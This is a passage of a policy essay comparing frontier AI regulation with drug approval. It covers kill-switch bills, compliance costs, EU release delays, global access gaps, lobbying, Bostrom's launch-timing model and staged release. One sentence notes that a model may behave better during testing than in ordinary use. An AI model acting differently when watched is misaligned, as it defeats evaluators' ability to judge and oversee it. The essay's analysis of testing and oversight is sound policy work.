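The FRONTIER Act has no binding safety standards and would rely on private verifiers licensed by the government. Supporters praised the July version as a uniform rule in place of a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, so it would do less for a startup that must follow them all. Senate negotiators had meanwhile drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

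A power that the government uses only in emergencies would have little effect on ordinary users' access. A licensing requirement would delay every advanced model, and the delay would depend on how many examiners the regulator had, as it did at the FDA before drug companies began paying for reviewers. But people waiting for a new AI model can keep using the last one, unlike patients who have run out of approved drugs. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, so a month's delay would have left its customers with a slightly older model. Users would lose more if a rule stopped a company from building the next model at all, as the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth could.

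A shutdown requirement could also restrict open models, whose files anyone can download, run and change. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). No developer can switch off copies on other people's computers. If Congress applied the duty to those copies, it would in effect ban the most powerful open models, which are the cheapest for a university or a poor country to adapt. California's legislature faced the same objection to SB 1047 and limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

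### What compliance costs

Nobody has measured what the new state laws cost companies. The nearest estimate comes from AEI, a free-market think tank. Its paper *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* examined a federal proposal that would have made developers of large models report to the Commerce Department. Officials expected a company to need 333 hours in the first year. AEI asked three chatbots, which gave figures of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, and concluded that officials underestimate such costs.

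Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and two of the three were close to the official figure. Even 1,140 hours at $200 an hour would cost $228,000, less than 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. Audits would cost more. If one cost $5 million, it would take about 1% of revenue at a company just above the threshold, but a negligible share of Google's.

The larger harm to access would come from delays or from companies deciding not to release models. California's law has had one public test of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI denied that the framework required them. The model stayed on sale during the dispute, so the law did not keep it from anyone.

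### Late releases in Europe

Europeans have waited for AI products, sometimes for more than a year.

| Product | First release | EU release | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
| Anthropic's chatbot Claude | July 2023 | May 2024 | The company gave no detailed reason |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
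| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed EU competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Withheld under the licence | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |

These delays were real, and Meta's case is the clearest loss for users of open models. But every product in the table came out before August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Companies and regulators mainly cited privacy and competition law, though Meta may also have had the coming AI Act in mind. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the US on the same day, five days after the duties began. Most large developers signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused and complained of legal uncertainty.

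In the spring of 2023, an order from Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks, which allowed economists to measure what people lose when a regulator blocks a chatbot. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University first studied about 8,000 programmers who used the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that get around internet blocks.

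In a later study of more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban varied with experience. Experienced Italian programmers did worse on routine tasks without ChatGPT, but less experienced ones, whom people often expect AI to help most, briefly produced more and better code.

Europe's rules do not seem to have held back the use of AI overall. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age people in the US used generative AI in the second half of 2025, ranking the country 24th in the world. The share was about 45% in Ireland, 44% in France and 42% in Spain. Europeans might have used AI even more without the delays, but a rich region can clearly have such rules without falling behind the US.

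### Who uses AI, and what stops the rest

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is much wider than any gap that regulation has produced. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used AI, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. Yan Liu and He Wang of the World Bank found that low-income countries, home to roughly one in twelve people, accounted for less than 1% of visits to ChatGPT in early 2024. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, using ChatGPT's own records, reported in 2025 that use was growing about four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a low base.

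Few of the poorest countries have laws on frontier models, so the main obstacles to using AI there are others, including internet access and price. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income ones. A standard $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of the World Bank's upper limit on average income for a low-income country. Free versions help but have tighter limits. In India, OpenAI launched a subscription at less than $5 a month in August 2025 and made it free for a year that November, so companies can cut prices quickly when they want a market.

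AI also costs more to use in some languages. Companies charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues at Oxford found in 2023 that the same passage could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. An app in a language that needs more tokens costs more to run, and its answers are often worse. Newer models have narrowed the difference.

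Developers also limit access themselves. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders, while taking part in the government's voluntary testing (TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026)). The company wanted defenders to find and fix software flaws before attackers could use the model. Thirteen days later it opened Carbon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its most expensive plan (EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026)). Selected researchers could get six months free, and the introductory price for developers was due to double after 30 November. For someone with little money, those prices are a much longer-lasting obstacle than the 13-day wait.

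The federal rule that came closest to keeping AI from poorer countries limited chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on the number of advanced AI chips that companies could export to most countries, including India and Brazil, to stop China from getting the chips through other countries. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. If it had survived, countries that wanted their own AI data centres would have had a strong access argument against it.

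Trump's order against state AI laws could itself reduce access to AI. It told the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the department considered too burdensome. The threat covered only money left over after states had paid to build networks, so it did not stop construction. But states could use that money to help people get online, and losing it would hurt residents who can't use AI because they have no connection.

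### Who gains from rules, and from their absence

Companies that oppose the rules spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. The fund's leaders argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. They may be right, but investors in AI companies would also profit from fewer rules.

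On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic had also backed SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would burden startups, as incumbents have often done.

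Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. His argument about SB 53 was the stronger one, because a startup below the threshold gains a small advantage over Anthropic, which has to publish its safety plans and risk assessments. The threshold also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have covered such companies by counting spending on AI as well as revenue, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

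OpenAI's position has shifted. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By December 2026 Altman and Brockman were calling for standards that keep people in control of AI. Their views may have changed with the technology. Wanting one national standard while opposing fifty state ones is also consistent, and a large company would find a single standard convenient.

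Sacks's accusation would be stronger against licensing. Google and Anthropic already have safety teams and long experience with government testers, so even if they never lobbied for the MONITOR Act, they might get through its reviews sooner than a new rival, as large drug companies did at the FDA. Congress could exempt small developers, but Newsom warned in his SB 1047 veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones.

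## How far do the lessons from medicine carry over to frontier AI?

Medicine's lessons about evidence carry over well to AI, but its lessons about who may take a risk do not. AI companies, like drug companies, would test more thoroughly if their sales depended on it. But a dying patient who takes an untested drug is mostly risking their own life, while a company that releases a dangerous model endangers other people. If the worst outcome is that everyone dies, even a small reduction in that risk can justify a delay that leads to many deaths. People disagree mainly about whether a delay would reduce the risk at all.

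### Where AI resembles medicine

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's review deadlines, has also examined whether drug-style approval could work for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that, besides keeping bad products out, approval leads companies to run more tests than they otherwise would. Companies also stay on good terms with the regulator because they will need approval for their next product. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, so they would have the same reason to do so.

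AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute, which is critical of large technology companies, thinks regulation could do the same for AI. It also notes that nobody agrees on what it means for AI to be effective (AI Now Institute (2024)). That is a problem for the access argument as well as for regulators. A trial can show what patients lose by waiting for a drug because the drug treats a named disease, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its benefits are mostly unmeasured.

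Medicine's record also gives reason to doubt promises to test later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Drugs usually harm only the people who take them, though thalidomide also harmed children in the womb. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the victims are patients who may never have used AI. The most serious dangers of frontier AI therefore do not meet the fourth of the five conditions, that the harm falls on those who accept the risk.

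AI is also harder to test than a drug. A drug is one molecule, whereas buyers can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software, which may change how dangerous it is. Doctors have also spent decades learning how drugs damage the liver or the heart, so researchers know which harms to look for. AI companies rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers tend to look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

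A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves can copy a model before its release. Approval at the point of sale may therefore come too late, so a regulator might also have to supervise the training of the largest models. Training at that scale is hard to hide because it needs huge data centres.

A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, which makes such a model easier to withdraw than a drug. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone that night (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Withdrawing the failed drug Makena took about four years. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new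 frontier models* (2026), and the company had no practical way to sort users by nationality. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Published models are much harder to withdraw than drugs, because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded.

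AI also changes faster than drugs do. A three-year trial of a chatbot would end long after most people had stopped using it. A one-year delay may do more harm in AI than in medicine, as *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues, because researchers use each model to help build the next and companies use it in many industries at once. But testers can also learn more in a year than they could in medicine, because AI can speed up the testing.

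### Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of superintelligence a serious subject, has made the most careful case against delaying it for long. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

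His first calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone instead, building it still raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

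In his second calculation, Bostrom estimates how long to delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and one in 1,400 afterwards, and that safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year cuts it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have lived on after a launch, so waiting also loses two points. The gain from waiting is slightly larger at first, and the best launch date is eight months away.

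If the starting risk is *p*, the death rates before and after the launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, and the risk falls continuously at rate *r*, the best wait is ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] / *r* years. If this is negative, waiting does not help.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
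| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because it is soon finished, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom then allows for people's impatience, a better quality of life after the launch and reluctance to gamble with one's life. These adjustments raise the best wait from 8 months to 13 in the example with a 20% risk. A launch at that point would still have about an 18% chance of killing everyone.

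Bostrom also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. In one version of the model, where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months, between finishing the system and releasing it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to release it sooner if it passes and later if it keeps failing. He says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

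Bostrom makes a version of the access argument. He points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many economists and philosophers think it should, the best launch date is earlier.

### Replies to Bostrom

The eight-month result depends heavily on the model's assumption that one person in 40 dies each year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. People have about 40 years left on average, but most of the deaths come late in that period, so fewer people would die during a short wait than the model assumes. At the real death rate, which is about 0.75% a year and would rise slowly as today's population ages, the best wait in the same example is about ten years. If the risk starts at 5%, the best choice is still to launch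 at once.

The model also leaves out everyone not yet born. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* objects that Bostrom, who made his name arguing for the importance of future generations, left them for later work. Bostrom replied to similar complaints that he sees the narrow view as one part of a fuller view, not as the correct one. But a small amount of concern for later generations makes the recommended wait much longer. When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

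Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the danger that something else, such as a nuclear war, ends civilisation first. Ordinary deaths do not count in this calculation, because humanity survives them. The whole table uses the example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year.

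| What the calculation counts | How long to wait |
|---|---|
| People alive today, with one in 40 dying each year | 8 months |
| People alive today, with real death rates | About 10 years |
| People alive today, each giving up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly chance that something else ends it | About 29 years |

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that everyone gets the 1,400 years, but poor people might get the treatments late or never. If only one person in ten got the longer life, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%, and if one in a hundred got it, to 25%. Those figures are averages, and a person who would never get the treatments gains nothing from the launch in this model and should accept no risk. The claim that poor people should want an early launch therefore depends on their getting the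 benefits, which is the third of the five conditions.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that the surgery comparison leaves out some of the patient's wishes, since people also want their children to live well and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people want their parents to live too, which is a reason to hurry. Haggstrom would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. That may be impossible in practice, but some kind of consent matters here because a failed launch would kill everyone, including those who refused, whereas a surgeon operates only on a patient who agreed.

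Another reader pointed out that the first calculation would also justify killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that average life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that killing people at random may be worse than letting a technology develop. His defence is reasonable, but he concedes by it that average life expectancy can't settle the question.

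There may also be slower ways to get the same benefits. Ordinary medicine, or AI built for particular tasks, might produce treatments against ageing, and Bostrom agrees that this could make a much longer wait worthwhile. Some of his readers wanted him to estimate how likely such treatments were.

### The break-even sum

A one-year delay that leads to 1 million additional deaths saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.0125 percentage points (1 million divided by the roughly 8 billion people alive). If superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to about 60 million additional deaths, and it would have to cut that chance by more than 0.75 points.

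| Lives lost through a one-year delay | Cut in the chance of everyone dying that makes up for it | The same cut as a share of a 10% risk | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125 points | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 6 million (a tenth of all deaths) | 0.075 points | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 60 million (all deaths) | 0.75 points | 7.5% | 75% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% can justify a year's delay if the safety work removes a tenth of that risk, even in the bottom row. Someone who puts it at 0.5% could not justify that delay on this basis even if the work removed all the risk.

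The calculation counts only lives. If the 60 million people would each have gained ten years, while everyone alive has 40 years to lose, the break-even figure falls from 0.75 points to about 0.19. Counting later generations lowers it much further. The calculation also leaves out disasters that kill some people but not everyone, permanent dictatorship, and benefits of AI that save no lives, such as higher incomes. Like the estimate based on Amodei's forecast, it assumes that delaying AI by a year delays every cure by a year.

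People disagree about the inputs because nobody can measure them. The FDA can estimate how often drugs fail from thousands of past failures, but AI has never caused human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some estimates. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei put it at 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are judgments, and they do not all refer to the same event.

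People know even less about what a year's delay would achieve. Those who think researchers can only make a system safe once they have it will expect little from an early pause, while those who think companies are rushing past problems they could solve will expect a lot. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the trade-off mathematically. An extra month of research makes later development safer, but the laboratory also runs the risks of its existing systems for another month. It also usually has more computing power when it resumes development than when it stopped.

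A delay could even raise the risk. Bostrom lists ways a pause might go wrong, such as work moving to less careful countries or into military programmes, or ability jumping suddenly when the pause ends. If a delay raised the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, in addition to any lives lost by waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe and works out when a pause would serve a country's own interest. A country well ahead of its rival may gain by pausing, but two nearly level countries may both race because each fears the other's lead more than the catastrophe. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on its length, who else delays and what they do with the time.

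### What "access and answers" would mean for AI

The parallel track gave AIDS patients both access to experimental drugs and evidence about whether they worked. Its nearest counterpart in AI is staged release, in which a company first gives a model to people who have an urgent use for it, continues testing, and opens it to everyone only if the results are good. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. A company has to complete the stages before it publishes the full model.

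In 2026 staged release became common for the most powerful models. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders first. When Anthropic brought its models back, it released Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations from 26 June and restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to the website American Companies. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method of misuse in more than 99% of test attempts. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

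These releases gave some people early access, but the public got few answers. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that nobody outside the talks knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It says that the government relied on spoken evidence about Fable and that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the order lifted. Cato thinks this may be worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA at least has to give reasons and companies can appeal its decisions. Officials could also use such powers to punish a company they dislike. Cato also opposes drug-style approval, but its complaint about secrecy would be fair even if the Fable order was justified.

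Choosing who gets access first creates another problem. Defenders in large American companies are easy for a developer to find and check. A hospital in Ghana may use the same software and face the same attackers, but is unlikely to be chosen. The old, sick and poor people Bostrom writes about would mostly come last too. A fairer scheme would reserve places for public hospitals and poorer countries' security teams, as ACT UP wanted places for people whom trials left out.

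The other half of the idea is subsidised use, in which governments or companies would pay for people to use AI and measure what happens to them. Penda Health's study in Nairobi did this for clinics. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank did it for schools in Nigeria, where they offered randomly chosen students six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot. The students who got the lessons did clearly better in tests, but the comparison group got no extra lessons, so it's unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from the AI. Comparing the chatbot lessons with ordinary tutoring would answer that. A six-week trial is also short enough to produce results before the model is out of date. These studies don't measure the danger of a catastrophe, but they would provide evidence about who benefits and by how much, which the access argument mostly lacks.

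Rules could also expire unless lawmakers renew them. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviews already expires every five years, so Congress has to look at the review deadlines again. Utah's permission for Doctronic's AI prescriptions lasts 12 months. Expiry suits AI because a threshold based on computing power may soon cover the wrong models. But Congress could let a safety rule lapse just when people needed it, as it did with the telehealth waivers. Companies might also put off complying with a rule they expected to lapse.

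An expiry date works better for an order against a single model. Congress could let the government hold back a release for 30 days, and require it to publish its reasons and win a court's approval for any longer delay. The published reasons would have to leave out details that could help attackers. The June order lasted 18 days, so this limit would have left the government enough time to act.
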